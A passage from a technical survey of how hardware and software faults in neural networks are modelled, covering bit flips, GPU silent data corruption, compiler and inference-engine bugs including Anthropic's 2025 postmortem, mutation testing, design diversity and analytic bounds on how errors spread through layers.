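The formulas predict that most flips hardly matter. Azziz, Ruospo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bi-LORD* on a small handwritten-digit classifier with 61,706 parameters, all smaller than 1 in magnitude. They flipped each of the 32 bit positions in 600 randomly chosen cases and measured accuracy on 500 images. At least half the flips in the highest exponent bit caused a serious loss of accuracy. The next four exponent bits were nearly always 1, so flipping one shrank the weight to almost nothing, which usually had little effect on the answers.

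In these results, bit flips resemble the faults described by the older rules. A flip that shrinks a weight by a factor of 10¹⁹ is effectively a weight stuck at zero. A flip in the highest exponent bit acts like a weight stuck at an enormous W. Flips in the fraction and the lowest exponent bits fall in between and resemble multiplicative noise.

Mubarik and colleagues measured how many low-order bits memory could leave unprotected in 16 networks for images, text and speech. In a severe test, they flipped the same bit in every value of the intermediate results under study. The lowest 6 of the 10 fraction bits in half precision, 4 of the 7 in bfloat16 and 15 of the 23 in 32-bit floating point could flip without pushing any network past its quality limit. For image classifiers, that limit was a loss of one percentage point of accuracy. Text-to-image generators were the least tolerant and so determined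 these figures, while most other networks could tolerate flips in several more bits. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) finds that flips in the highest exponent bit of half precision do the worst damage in language models too.

A single particle can also flip bits in several neighbouring memory cells. Most memory faults are still single flips, but larger groups become more likely as circuits shrink, so *UniCASE* (2026) models flips of one, two or three adjacent bits. When Mubarik and colleagues flipped two or three adjacent bits, the number of safe bits fell by at most one for each additional flip. The highest flipped bit largely determines the size of the error, so a single flip at that position approximates the whole group well.

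### Deriving the rules from circuits

A fault model chosen for convenience may describe something that never happens on a real chip, so some models are instead derived from physical defects. *Physically realistic fault models for analog CMOS neural networks* (Feltham and Maly, 1991) presents a general method for doing this and applies it to analog circuits with binary values and weights fixed in advance. The method was used to evaluate how sensitive the circuits were to defects, which helps in designing circuits that make full use of a network's potential to tolerate them. *On fault probabilities and yield models for VLSI neural networks* (Furth and Andreou, 1997) refines the framework to estimate how probable faults are and what share of chips would work. Its analysis covers only networks laid out directly in silicon, with separate hardware for each part.

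*Self-Testing Analog Spiking Neuron Circuit*, by El-Sayed, Camuñas-Mesa and colleagues, shows the steps in more detail for a spiking neuron, which adds up incoming pulses as a voltage and sends a pulse of its own when the voltage reaches a threshold. The researchers started with unwanted spots and voids on the chip's surface and translated these into open or shorted transistors and capacitors, and into capacitors 50 per cent too large or too small. They then put one defect at a time into a simulated neuron of 14 transistors and 2 capacitors. Some of the capacitor errors were harmless because the neuron could be tuned to compensate, so a fault model does not need to include every physical defect. With ordinary manufacturing variation, about 30 per cent of the simulated neurons failed to produce all four of their intended firing patterns even without a defect.

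*Spiking Neuron Hardware-Level Fault Modeling* turned transistor simulations of this kind into rules for a whole neuron. According to Stratigopoulos, in *Reliability of Spiking Neural Network VLSI Implementations*, 31 defects in a different neuron circuit left it unable to function and 15 changed only the timing of its pulses. A further 1,000 simulations of random manufacturing variation also produced only timing changes. Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues, in *Neuron Fault Tolerance in Spiking Neural Networks*, then used these behaviours in 2021 to test complete networks. A dead neuron never sends a pulse, and a saturated neuron sends one at every time step. For timing faults, they varied the constant τ in the formula for how one incoming pulse affects the neuron's voltage after a time t:

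(t/τ) · e^(1 − t/τ)

A smaller τ makes the effect briefer, so the voltage builds up less and the neuron fires less often.

They injected single faults into two trained networks, one for handwritten digits and one for hand gestures. Dead neurons reduced accuracy only in the last hidden layer and the output layer, whereas saturated neurons could reduce it in any layer. In the digit network, τ in the last hidden layer had to fall by more than 80 per cent before accuracy dropped, and the loss never exceeded 10 per cent. Extreme timing faults also become dead or saturated faults, since a neuron with too small a τ eventually stops firing and one with too large a τ may fire all the time. For many purposes, "dead" and "saturated" therefore adequately describe what a defect does to a spiking neuron, although the gesture network's output layer was quite sensitive to timing faults.

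Researchers now do the same for graphics processors. *LLM-PRISM* simulated faults in the design of NVIDIA's H100 chip and recorded more than 6,000 error patterns. A stuck bit in a tensor core, the circuit that multiplies blocks of numbers, flipped the same bit position in 3 × 3 patches of a matrix. A fault at the output of a multiply-and-add unit mostly disturbed low and middle bits but occasionally produced a huge error. A faulty line of cache memory corrupted a whole row.

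Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, injected stuck-at faults into the logic gates of a data-centre GPU and ran 63 small test programs. The programs produced about 600 million wrong values without triggering an alarm. Of these, 50.68 per cent had become zero and 1.01 per cent were infinite or undefined. The rest were ordinary-looking numbers. Fewer than 40 per cent of those had only one flipped bit, and exponent bits flipped least often, probably because the circuits that handle exponents are simpler.

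This contradicts the common practice of flipping one randomly chosen bit. It also strengthens the case for the old rule of setting a value to zero, though many of the zeros appeared because a control fault prevented the GPU from writing a result to output memory that already contained zeros. A program that reuses memory would find an old result there instead, much like the receivers on May and Hammerstrom's wafer.

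### The worst value or a distribution

Once a study has listed the values a fault can produce, it can assume the worst of them or give each a probability. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui assume the worst in their analysis of crashes, where the units with the largest outgoing weights fail on an input for which they should have sent nearly 1. A guarantee obtained this way holds for every crash the model allows, however unlikely.

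Assuming the worst case can overstate the effect of a fault. Suppose 10 hidden units crash, each with an outgoing weight of 0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case, all the signs agree, every unit should have sent 1, and the output changes by 0.1. If the signs are random and each unit should have sent 0.5, the losses partly cancel and a typical change is about 0.016. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, 2017) therefore bounds the expected error when units crash, and this bound can be calculated without testing every combination of failures. Even this bound can be too pessimistic for the average case.

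A useful error distribution for bit flips in floating-point numbers has to keep the bit positions separate, because neither the worst value nor the average is much use alone. The worst value is so large that no network could be guaranteed to tolerate it. The average change over all 32 possible flips of a 32-bit weight of 0.5 is about 5 × 10³⁶, yet 31 of those flips change the weight by 1 or less. Noise with the same variance is a poor substitute because it produces many moderate errors, while bit flips produce a few enormous ones. Mubarik and colleagues compared the two at equal variance and found that the flips gave a signal-to-noise ratio 28 to 40 decibels lower, or roughly 600 to 10,000 times more squared error. Tung and colleagues propose drawing the type of error first (zero, infinite, undefined or an ordinary wrong number) and then, for ordinary wrong numbers, drawing the flipped bits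 from the frequencies they measured in the relevant part of the chip.

Such a distribution is useful only to the extent that it matches the hardware and the workload. Tung and colleagues derived their figures from stuck-at faults in one GPU design, and they cite reports from ordinary processors in which 72 to 98 per cent of the corrupted values had a single flipped bit. Worst-case analysis doesn't need these figures, so it is safer for a system that must never fail in a certain way, but it is nearly useless for estimating how often a data centre will produce wrong answers.

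A simple model of a fault's effect is good enough if a more detailed one would lead to the same conclusion. Sometimes the simple model reproduces the effect exactly. Bosio and colleagues describe a method that represents a faulty multiplier by a wrong input, Î = Ô/W, where Ô is the faulty product and W is the weight. For example, if a multiplier with a weight of 0.5 returns 0.6 instead of 0.4, changing the input from 0.8 to 1.2 gives the same faulty product. Healthy multipliers also receive the changed input, so the method has to restore their correct results afterwards. It cannot work when the weight is zero.

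In other cases a simple rule would be badly wrong. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) describes stuck-at faults on internal wires of a design for the TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. Four faulty multiply-and-add units, about 0.005 per cent of the total, reduced the accuracy of a speech-recognition network from 74.13 to 39.69 per cent. A wire stuck at 1 in a high-order position of an adder can add a large number to every sum that passes through it. A model that set the products of those four units to zero would probably predict almost no loss, because it would remove only about one product in 20,000.

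## How are software faults modelled?

A software fault is a mistake in code, settings, data handling or a tool such as a compiler. A model of it needs the same four parts as a model of a hardware fault: location, manifestation, timing and number. The location is a line of code, a setting or a set of training examples. The timing depends on conditions instead of chance. For example, a mistake in the handling of empty inputs has no effect until someone sends an empty input, and a mistake in code for one type of chip has no effect on any other. The number is simple because every copy of the program contains the same mistake. Running three copies therefore does not help, although it works against many hardware faults.

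Physics is also less useful for modelling software faults. May and Hammerstrom could estimate the probability of a defect from a circuit's area, but nothing comparable predicts where a programmer will make a mistake. Researchers therefore start from mistakes that people have made.

### Collecting real mistakes

Much later work relies on the classification by Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019). They read 1,059 documents in which developers discussed or repaired problems: 477 discussions from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and 271 reports and proposed changes and 311 finished code changes from the code-sharing site GitHub. All concerned TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, the most popular frameworks for building and training networks. At least two people labelled each document with the cause of the problem, and the team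 then grouped similar labels into categories. Only 149 documents described a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 instances, for a total of 375 across 92 types of fault.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | structure of the network | too many layers, or an unsuitable nonlinear function |
| Tensors and inputs | arrays of numbers with the wrong shape, type or format | rows and columns swapped |
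| Training | data, loss function, and settings such as the learning rate | wrong labels on training examples |
| GPU usage | use of graphics processors | faulty transfer of data to the GPU |
| API | calls to the framework's functions | a missing call |

The mix of faults differed greatly between the documents and the interviews. Arrays of the wrong shape came up 21 times in the documents and 5 times in the interviews, while a shortage of training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the documents. An array of the wrong shape often stops the program with an error message, which a developer can post online. A shortage of data only makes the network perform poorly. A fault model based only on public bug reports would therefore miss many of the mistakes that produce no error message.

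When the team surveyed 21 other developers, 95 per cent had met problems with training data but only 24 per cent had met a missing, redundant or wrong layer. The taxonomy counts a badly chosen learning rate as a fault even though the program runs exactly as written. Research on hardware faults would treat the resulting wrong answers as part of the network's normal error rate. The taxonomy leaves out ordinary programming errors and mistakes inside the frameworks.

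### Frameworks, compilers and serving systems

Newer studies cover the software that runs the network. A compiler translates the network into instructions for a particular chip and rearranges the calculation to make it faster. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 116 confirmed bugs that made compiled networks give wrong outputs without any warning, a form of silent data corruption caused by software. Such bugs accounted for 57 of the 138 high-priority reports about this compiler in one year, almost as many as crashes. One of them kept the language model OLMo from converging during training.

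The most common type, with 25 cases, involved programs that change stored numbers in place. Two variables can refer to the same numbers, so a change made through one should also appear in the other, but the compiler sometimes failed to preserve this link. Another type appears only when a network is run repeatedly. In one example, a network should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 over six runs, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because the compiler reused an outdated translation. Five existing testing tools together detected only 33.8 per cent of the bugs in a benchmark, and none of those that arose when the compiler first read in the network. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) studies that stage, sorting 123 bugs into 7 groups of causes and reporting 23 new bugs in later releases.

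*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs in five widely used systems for running trained language models. Crashes made up 65 per cent, unexpected outputs 13 per cent and silent errors 1 per cent. These shares reflect what users noticed and reported, so they probably understate silent errors. In one of the systems, Llama.cpp, simultaneous requests interfered with each other because they shared a variable that should have been separate for each request. Testing one request at a time could not have revealed this bug.

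Training a large model on many chips introduces more kinds of bugs. In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025), Yu and colleagues studied 308 fixed bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI and found causes specific to distributed computing, such as errors in allocation and in communication between machines. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) lists 34 symptoms and 28 root causes and assigns them to stages of training and operation.

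### Three bugs in a working language model

In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of answers from Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic explains them in unusual detail in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the postmortem to 17 September.

| Location | Manifestation | Outcome | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
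| Rule that assigns requests to servers | short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | worse answers | began 5 August, fix deployed 4 September |
| Settings of the TPU servers | some highly unlikely tokens received high probabilities | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler for TPUs | the most probable token sometimes disappeared | worse answers from Claude Haiku 3.5, and possibly from two other models | began 25 or 26 August, removed on 4 and 12 September |

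The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across its servers, and the share rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour. The change sent more requests to the faulty rule, though it was not itself a mistake.

The compiler fault goes back further, to December 2024. Claude produces text by calculating a probability for every possible next token and choosing at random among the most probable ones. Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token when the randomness was set to zero, a setting at which the model should always choose it. Claude calculated the probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed, so different parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable. For example,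 probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005 both round to 0.4004 in bfloat16 but remain different in 32 bits. The engineers added a workaround.

In late August 2025 they deployed a rewrite that dealt with the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding another bug. The program used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the compiled version of that method sometimes returned completely wrong results. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the fault had been dormant and the rewrite activated it.

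Losing one token can greatly change the probabilities of the others. Suppose the correct next word, "Paris", has a probability of 0.90 and "Lyon" has 0.04. If "Paris" is lost and the program rescales the remaining 0.10 to sum to 1, the probability of "Lyon" rises to 0.40.

The error appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip processes together). It also changed depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, so a systematic fault can look random to a user. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

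Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints from users prompted the investigation. The engineers then switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and accepted a small loss of speed.

### Making mistakes on purpose

Mutation testing deliberately adds bugs to measure whether the available tests would catch similar ones in a new network, which a record of past bugs can't show. *DeepMutation* (2018), an early version for neural networks, altered either the training data and program or the trained network itself. When Humbatova and colleagues compared the mutation rules published by 2019 with their taxonomy, only 6 of the 92 fault types had a matching rule, and no real fault resembled a change to the weights after training.

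Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, therefore derived their rules from real faults. Their method works as follows:

1. Define the mutation operators, which are rules for introducing one type of mistake. The researchers went through three collections of real faults and discarded those that always crash the program, since any test would reveal them. This gave 35 operators, such as "give some of the training examples wrong labels", and the DeepCrime tool implements 24.
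2. Apply one operator to the program. The altered program is called a mutant.
3. Train the original and the mutant 20 times each. Training starts from random weights, so even the same program produces a different network each time.
4. Compare the two sets of accuracies on the test data. The test set "kills" the mutant, meaning that it detects the mistake, if the difference is both statistically significant (p < 0.05) and large enough to matter.

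DeepCrime measures the size of the difference with Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by their typical spread, and requires a value of at least 0.5. Suppose the original averages 98.0 per cent and the mutant 97.8 per cent, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Then d is 1 and p is about 0.003, so the test set kills the mutant. If the researchers had trained each program only once, the mutant would have scored higher than the original about a quarter of the time.

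Eight of the 24 operators have a setting that makes the mistake steadily more or less severe. For "remove training data", DeepCrime first tries removing 99 per cent, then 49.5 per cent, and keeps halving the range until it finds the mildest removal that the test set detects. It does the same with the training data in place of the test data, because a network is most sensitive to the examples it learned from. The mutation score for one operator is

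MS = |K_test ∩ K_train| / |K_train|

where K_test and K_train are the settings at which the test data and the training data kill the mutant. If the training data detect any removal from 5 to 99 per cent and the test data only from 25 to 99 per cent, the score is 0.74/0.94, or 0.79. The overall score is the average over all operators.

A low score shows developers where they need more tests. *DeepMetis* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) generated extra test inputs to kill surviving mutants. In a further experiment, which left out one mutant and generated inputs from the others, the enlarged test set killed the missing mutant 82 per cent of the time on average. The added tests could therefore detect faults they had not been designed for, although these faults were still artificial.

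### How realistic are the mutants?

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared mutants with 86 real faults from four public collections. They trained every version five times. For each test input t, they recorded the share of trainings in which the original network was right and the altered one wrong. With mₜ as this share for the mutant and rₜ for the real fault, they calculated two measures:

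coupling = Σ min(mₜ, rₜ) / Σ mₜ

overlap = Σ min(mₜ, rₜ) / Σ max(mₜ, rₜ)

Coupling is high if the inputs that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. Overlap is high only if the same inputs expose both equally often. Suppose three images expose the mutant in 40, 20 and 0 per cent of training runs, and the real fault in 80, 20 and 100 per cent. The coupling is 0.6/0.6 = 1, but the overlap is 0.6/2.0 = 0.3.

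Most of DeepCrime's operators had a median coupling above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6, so tests that catch their mutants have a fair chance of catching the real fault. The mutants are still poor copies of that fault, with a median overlap of only about 0.15 to 0.25. Operators that alter an already trained network did worse. DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults, with ties counted in their favour, and the highest median overlap for 64.

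Several of the weaker operators are the same as hardware fault models. One sets a unit's output to zero, as the crash model does, and another adds Gaussian noise to the weights. Injecting hardware faults into a trained network is therefore not a good way to find out how well its tests would reveal a programming mistake.

DeepCrime had some advantage in this comparison because its operators come from the same kind of developer reports as the 86 faults. It makes only one change per mutant, whereas real faults often combine several. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) assigns more than one fault type to a repair that changes, for example, both the loss function and the nonlinear function of the last layer. The networks in the comparison had only 3 to 29 layers, but generating the mutants still took days for some of them. Training a large language model twenty times per mutant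 would be impractical. None of the operators represents a compiler bug.

### Building different versions

Tests will miss some mistakes, so a system may have to tolerate them. One approach is design diversity, in which developers build several versions separately and let them vote, hoping that the versions will not fail on the same inputs. *Combining diverse neural nets* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 1997) applied this idea from software engineering to neural networks. It cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate teams of programmers still tended to make similar errors because they misunderstood the same parts of the task. Networks are easier to vary than programs, since a developer can change the starting weights, the structure or the training data.

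Sharkey and Sharkey distinguish four levels of diversity on a given test set:

- Level 1: no input defeats more than one network.
- Level 2: some inputs defeat several networks, but the majority is always right.
- Level 3: the majority is sometimes wrong, but at least one network is always right.
- Level 4: some inputs defeat every network.

If two networks each fail on a share p of inputs, and the correlation between their failures is r, they fail together on a share

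p² + r · p(1 − p)

If p is 2 per cent and r is 0, the second network fails on 2 per cent of the inputs on which the first fails. If r is 0.95, this rises to about 95 per cent. A majority vote among three fully independent networks with this error rate would fail on 0.12 per cent of inputs. If the three always failed together, the vote would fail on 2 per cent, the same as a single network.

Sharkey and Sharkey measured these correlations on networks that diagnosed fuel-injection faults in a simulated ship's engine.

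| What differed between the networks | Correlation between their failures |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Training examples, all of cylinder pressure | 0.17 to 0.90 |
| Type of measurement (pressure, temperature or both) | three quarters within 0.05 of zero, highest 0.77 |

Retraining the same network from new starting weights therefore added almost no protection. Using different measurements helped far more, though the correlation of 0.77 was between a network that used temperature and one that used both temperature and pressure.

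The researchers then selected three networks that never failed together on 314 test cases, which guaranteed that their majority vote would be right on those cases. The vote was also right on all 100 cases in a second test, but this is weak evidence, because a single network with a 2 per cent error rate would get all 100 right about 13 per cent of the time.

Diverse networks can also share software. Networks trained on different data depend on the same compiler if they run on the same system, and a compiler bug can affect all of them. Using different serving systems would help, but Liu and colleagues found similar patterns of bug symptoms and causes in the five they studied, with correlations above 0.5. This shows that separate teams make the same types of mistake, but it doesn't show that their systems fail on the same prompts. Separately developed systems may also use the same components.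 For example, vLLM, one of the five, includes the PyTorch compiler that Li and colleagues examined.

Claude already runs on three types of chip, and the TPU compiler bug could not affect the other two. But each request ran on only one of them, so there was no second answer to compare.

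## How does an error spread through a network, and what stops it?

An error spreads because each unit's output is an input to the next layer. Suppose a unit should send y but sends y + ε. A following unit that receives this value through a weight w computes the sum s + wε instead of s, and its own output is wrong by

e = f(s + wε) − f(s)

The weight enlarges or shrinks the error, and the nonlinear function f determines how much of the shift in the sum reaches the output.

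Suppose a network has logistic units, with f(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and one that should send 0.8 crashes, so the next layer receives 0 from it. If its outgoing weights are all 1.5, every weighted sum in that layer falls by 1.2.

| Sum before | Output before | Sum after | Output after | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 2.8 | 0.943 | −0.04 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −1.2 | 0.231 | −0.27 |

The same crash disturbs the second unit almost seven times as much as the first. The logistic curve is steepest at a sum of 0, where its slope is 0.25, and the slope falls to 0.018 at a sum of 4.

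Along a single path, the error soon fades. If the unit at 0 feeds another unit at 0 through a weight of 1.5, the second unit's output changes by only 0.10. But a crashed unit disturbs a whole layer. If ten units at 0 feed the same unit through weights of 1.5, their errors together shift its input by 4.0, and its output falls by 0.48. If the weights had mixed signs, the errors would partly cancel.

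### When a unit absorbs an error

Piuri works out how far a sum can move before the unit's output becomes unacceptable. His sigmoid ranges from −1 to 1:

f(s) = (1 − e⁻ˢ)/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Let μ be the largest acceptable output error, s′ the faulty sum, and g the inverse of f, which gives the sum that produces a certain output. A saturated unit, one on the flat part of the curve near 1, masks the error if

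s′ ≥ g(1 − μ)

Near −1 the condition is s′ ≤ −g(1 − μ). In the steep transition region between the flat parts, the sum has a limit on each side:

g(f(s) − μ) ≤ s′ ≤ g(f(s) + μ)

With μ = 0.1, g(0.9) is 2.94. A unit at a sum of 5 can therefore absorb a fall of 2.06 and a rise of any size. A unit at a sum of 0 has to stay between −0.20 and 0.20, so it can absorb a fall only about a tenth as large.

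Training can push units into saturation, where the activation curve is flat and small input errors barely change the output. Piuri points out that this slows both learning and operation and requires more precise weights. It also does not guarantee protection against large errors, because an input shift of −10 can move a unit from one flat part of the curve to the other and reverse its output.

For small errors, he replaces the curve with its tangent and follows all the errors in a layer at once:

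Eₘ ≈ F′ₘ Wₘ Eₘ₋₁

Here Eₘ is the list of output errors in layer m, Wₘ holds the weights into that layer, and F′ₘ holds the slopes of its units. Repeating the step gives the error at the network's output for one input. In the crash example, the tangent gives a predicted change of 0.30 for the unit at 0, close to the true 0.27, but 0.021 for the unit at 4, about half the true change. Piuri warns that faults in digital hardware often cause errors too large for this approximation.

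### The probability of a wrong sign

If the activation function f is a step function, a unit's output is either right or completely wrong. Dzwonczyk (1991), in *Quantitative Failure Models of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, calculated how often such units give the wrong output when their weights fail. In this model, all inputs and outputs are +1 or −1, and a unit's output is the sign of its weighted sum.

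The calculation is geometric. A unit's n weights form an arrow in a space with n dimensions, and a plane at right angles to the arrow separates the inputs that give +1 from those that give −1. A weight fault turns the arrow by some angle φ, and the plane turns with it. The unit misclassifies the inputs that lie between the old plane and the new one. If the inputs point evenly in all directions, as combinations of +1 and −1 nearly do when n is large, the probability of a wrong output is

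P = E[φ]/π

where E[φ] is the average angle over all possible directions of the arrow.

If the arrow has length 1 and weight k drops to zero, the arrow turns by an angle φ, where sin φ = |wₖ|. The average size of one weight in a random arrow is about 0.8/√n, so P is about 0.25/√n. Reversing a weight's sign turns the arrow about twice as far. A weight stuck at +1 or −1 is as large as the length of the whole original arrow, so it turns the arrow by about 45 degrees regardless of the number of inputs. Dzwonczyk estimated the probabilities from 100,000 random trials per case.

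| Inputs | One weight at zero | One weight reversed | One weight at +1 or −1 | A tenth of the weights at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.081 | 0.161 | 0.258 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.051 | 0.251 | 0.099 |
| 500 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.251 | 0.102 |

A single zeroed weight has less effect when there are more inputs, but adding inputs gives no protection if the number of faults grows in proportion. The trials assume random weights, whereas trained weights have a structure that can make some far more important than others.

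To follow the error through the layers, Dzwonczyk treats a wrong input as a reversed weight, since both change the sign of the same product. If the faulty unit is wrong with probability p₀, each unit in the next layer is wrong with probability p₁ = p₀ × P(one weight reversed). In the layer after that, the calculation assumes that a share p₁ of each unit's inputs is wrong, which gives

p₂ = (1/π) · arccos(1 − 2p₁)

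The thesis applies this to a network with layers of 100, 100 and 10 units and one zeroed weight in the first layer. With p₀ = 0.025, p₁ is 0.00125 and p₂ is 0.023. The probability that at least one of the ten outputs is wrong is 1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰, or 0.21.

That figure is impossible. The network has only one fault, so its output can be wrong only when the faulty unit is wrong, which happens 2.5 per cent of the time. The method averages too early. For any given input, the second layer has either no wrong units or about five, but the formula uses the average, 0.125, for every input. If the faulty unit is wrong, the same formulas give a probability of about 0.8 that an output is wrong too. Multiplying this by 0.025, the probability that the faulty unit is wrong, gives about 0.02 overall.

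Dzwonczyk blamed full connectivity for spreading errors and proposed a sparse four-layer network in which each unit has only ten inputs. The estimate for this network was 0.001, but it includes only one of the ten inputs through which an error can reach each output unit. Including all ten raises the estimate to about 0.01. Sparse connections still help in the corrected figures, but by a factor of about 2 instead of 200.

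### The worst case across many layers

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui bound the output error for smooth units and any number of failures. Their network has L hidden layers and a linear output. If fₗ units fail in each layer l, the output changes by at most

Fep = C · Σₗ fₗ · K^(L−l) · w^(L+1) · Πⱼ (Nⱼ − fⱼ) · w^(j)

The sum runs over the hidden layers, l = 1 to L, and the product over the layers after the failure, j = l + 1 to L. The other symbols are:

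- C, the largest value a faulty unit can send, which is 1 for crashed logistic units
- K, the greatest steepness of the nonlinear function, which is 1/4 for the logistic function
- Nⱼ, the number of units in layer j
- w^(j), the size of the largest weight into layer j, so that w^(L+1) is the largest weight into the output

The bound applies the same step at each layer. A faulty unit shifts each sum in the next layer by at most C × w, where w is the largest weight, and the nonlinear function multiplies that shift by at most K. All the healthy units in that layer then pass their errors on, so each layer between the fault and the output multiplies the bound by about K × N × w, where N is the number of units in the layer. For units that send arbitrary values, C should strictly be the largest change in the unit's output, because a unit that should send 1 but sends −C is wrong by C + 1.

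The table gives the bound for one crash in a network with three hidden layers of ten units each.

| Largest weight | Steepness K | Factor per layer | Crash in layer 3 | Crash in layer 2 | Crash in layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

An error grows as it passes through the layers only when the factor exceeds 1. Below 1, the error shrinks at each layer, so the most harmful crash is the one nearest the output. A network tolerates the failures if Fep is less than ε − ε′, the extra error that its task allows. Lower weights and activation functions with gentler slopes make this condition easier to meet, but El Mhamdi and Guerraoui note that the network may then need more units and longer training.

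The same reasoning applies to rounding, which puts a small error in every unit instead of a large one in a few. The designer replaces C with the largest rounding error in each layer and counts all the units. The bound is less restrictive in convolutional networks, where each unit receives inputs from only a small region of the previous layer.

The bound assumes that the weights and their signs are the worst possible and that every later unit is at its steepest point. Suppose a network has two hidden layers of 100 logistic units and a largest weight of 1. The bound for one crash in the first layer is 25. But if typical weights are 0.1 with random signs, typical slopes are 0.2 and the crashed unit should have sent 0.5, the output typically changes by about 0.01, which is about 2,500 times smaller than the bound.

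### Small random failures

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, replaced the worst case with a probability. Each unit in a layer crashes independently with a small probability p, and they estimate the mean and variance of the resulting output error Δ. If yᵢ is the healthy output of unit i and F the output of the network, then

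mean of Δ ≈ −p · Σ yᵢ · ∂F/∂yᵢ

variance of Δ ≈ p · Σ (yᵢ · ∂F/∂yᵢ)²

The product yᵢ · ∂F/∂yᵢ estimates how much the output would change if unit i crashed and output zero. Computing all these products takes about as long as running the network once, whereas an exact answer requires running the network for every possible combination of crashes.

The estimates assume continuity, meaning that as a layer gets wider, neighbouring units compute increasingly similar functions and the network approaches a smooth limit with bounded first and second derivatives. If D is a bound on those derivatives and n is the width of the layer, the neglected terms are at most Dr² in the mean and Dr³ in the variance, with r = p + 1/n. Ordinary training does not make neighbouring units similar, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues add a penalty for differences between neighbours, although they expect convolutional networks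 and networks with duplicated units to meet the assumption. They also assume that p is at most about 0.001, and their guarantee then needs at least 1,000 units in the layer.

Two simple networks show why similarity matters. Suppose each unit crashes independently with probability p. If the output is the average of n units that all send 1, crashes lower it by p on average, with a variance of about p/n. If the output copies a single unit, the average loss is still p, but the variance is about p however many units there are. Extra units reduce the variance only if the network spreads the computation across them, and they do not reduce the average loss.

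In the main experiment, the researchers trained sigmoid networks of about 100 units to recognise handwritten digits. They used ten levels of dropout, which randomly silences units during training, and then crashed first-layer units with a probability of 0.05. Dropout makes networks more tolerant of crashes, so a good formula should rank the networks by how much dropout they had received. The variance formula put 3.6 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, while the mean formula misordered 40.8 per cent, not much better than guessing. A bound that multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, which they equate with the 2017 bound, misordered 24.8 per cent when used for the mean and 31.7 per cent when used for the variance.

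Other tests confirmed that the variance falls as 1/n in digit networks trained with the smoothness penalty. The formulas also predicted the size of the error in VGG16, a large image classifier. However, the crash probability in the ranking test was at least 50 times higher than the theory assumes. The approximation can also fail for the rectified units in the standard form of VGG16, because their slope jumps at zero.

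The final guarantee is looser than the estimates behind it because it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large deviation from the variance alone. For the averaging network with n = 1,000 and p = 0.001, the inequality guarantees only that the chance of losing at least 0.01 is at most about 1.2 per cent. The true chance is about one in ten million, because at least ten units would have to crash when the expected number is one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues had to take the median output of 20 copies of a digit network to guarantee an error below 0.009 with a failure probability of 0.00001.

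### Rectified units and very large errors

Most modern networks replace the sigmoid with functions that do not level off for large positive sums. *From Arithmetic to Logic* analyses one such function, the rectified linear unit. When the healthy sum s is positive and a fault shifts it by ξ, the output changes by ξ if the sum stays positive, and by −s otherwise. In the crash example, a rectified unit at a sum of 4 would lose the full 1.2, compared with 0.04 for the logistic unit. At a sum of −4 it would lose nothing, because its output is already 0.

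Rectified units therefore absorb many small errors and everything beyond the first s of a large negative shift, but they pass on large positive errors in full. This lack of an upper limit matters most for flips in high exponent bits. A sigmoid would limit the error at the first unit by keeping its output below 1.

*Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) confirms in bit-flip tests that bounded activation functions help contain errors. But the activation function also affects which weights the network learns, and some weights are more vulnerable to bit flips than others. In one layer of the sigmoid network, about 28 per cent of the parameters would exceed 1 if one middle exponent bit flipped. A weight of 0.005, for example, would become 1.28.

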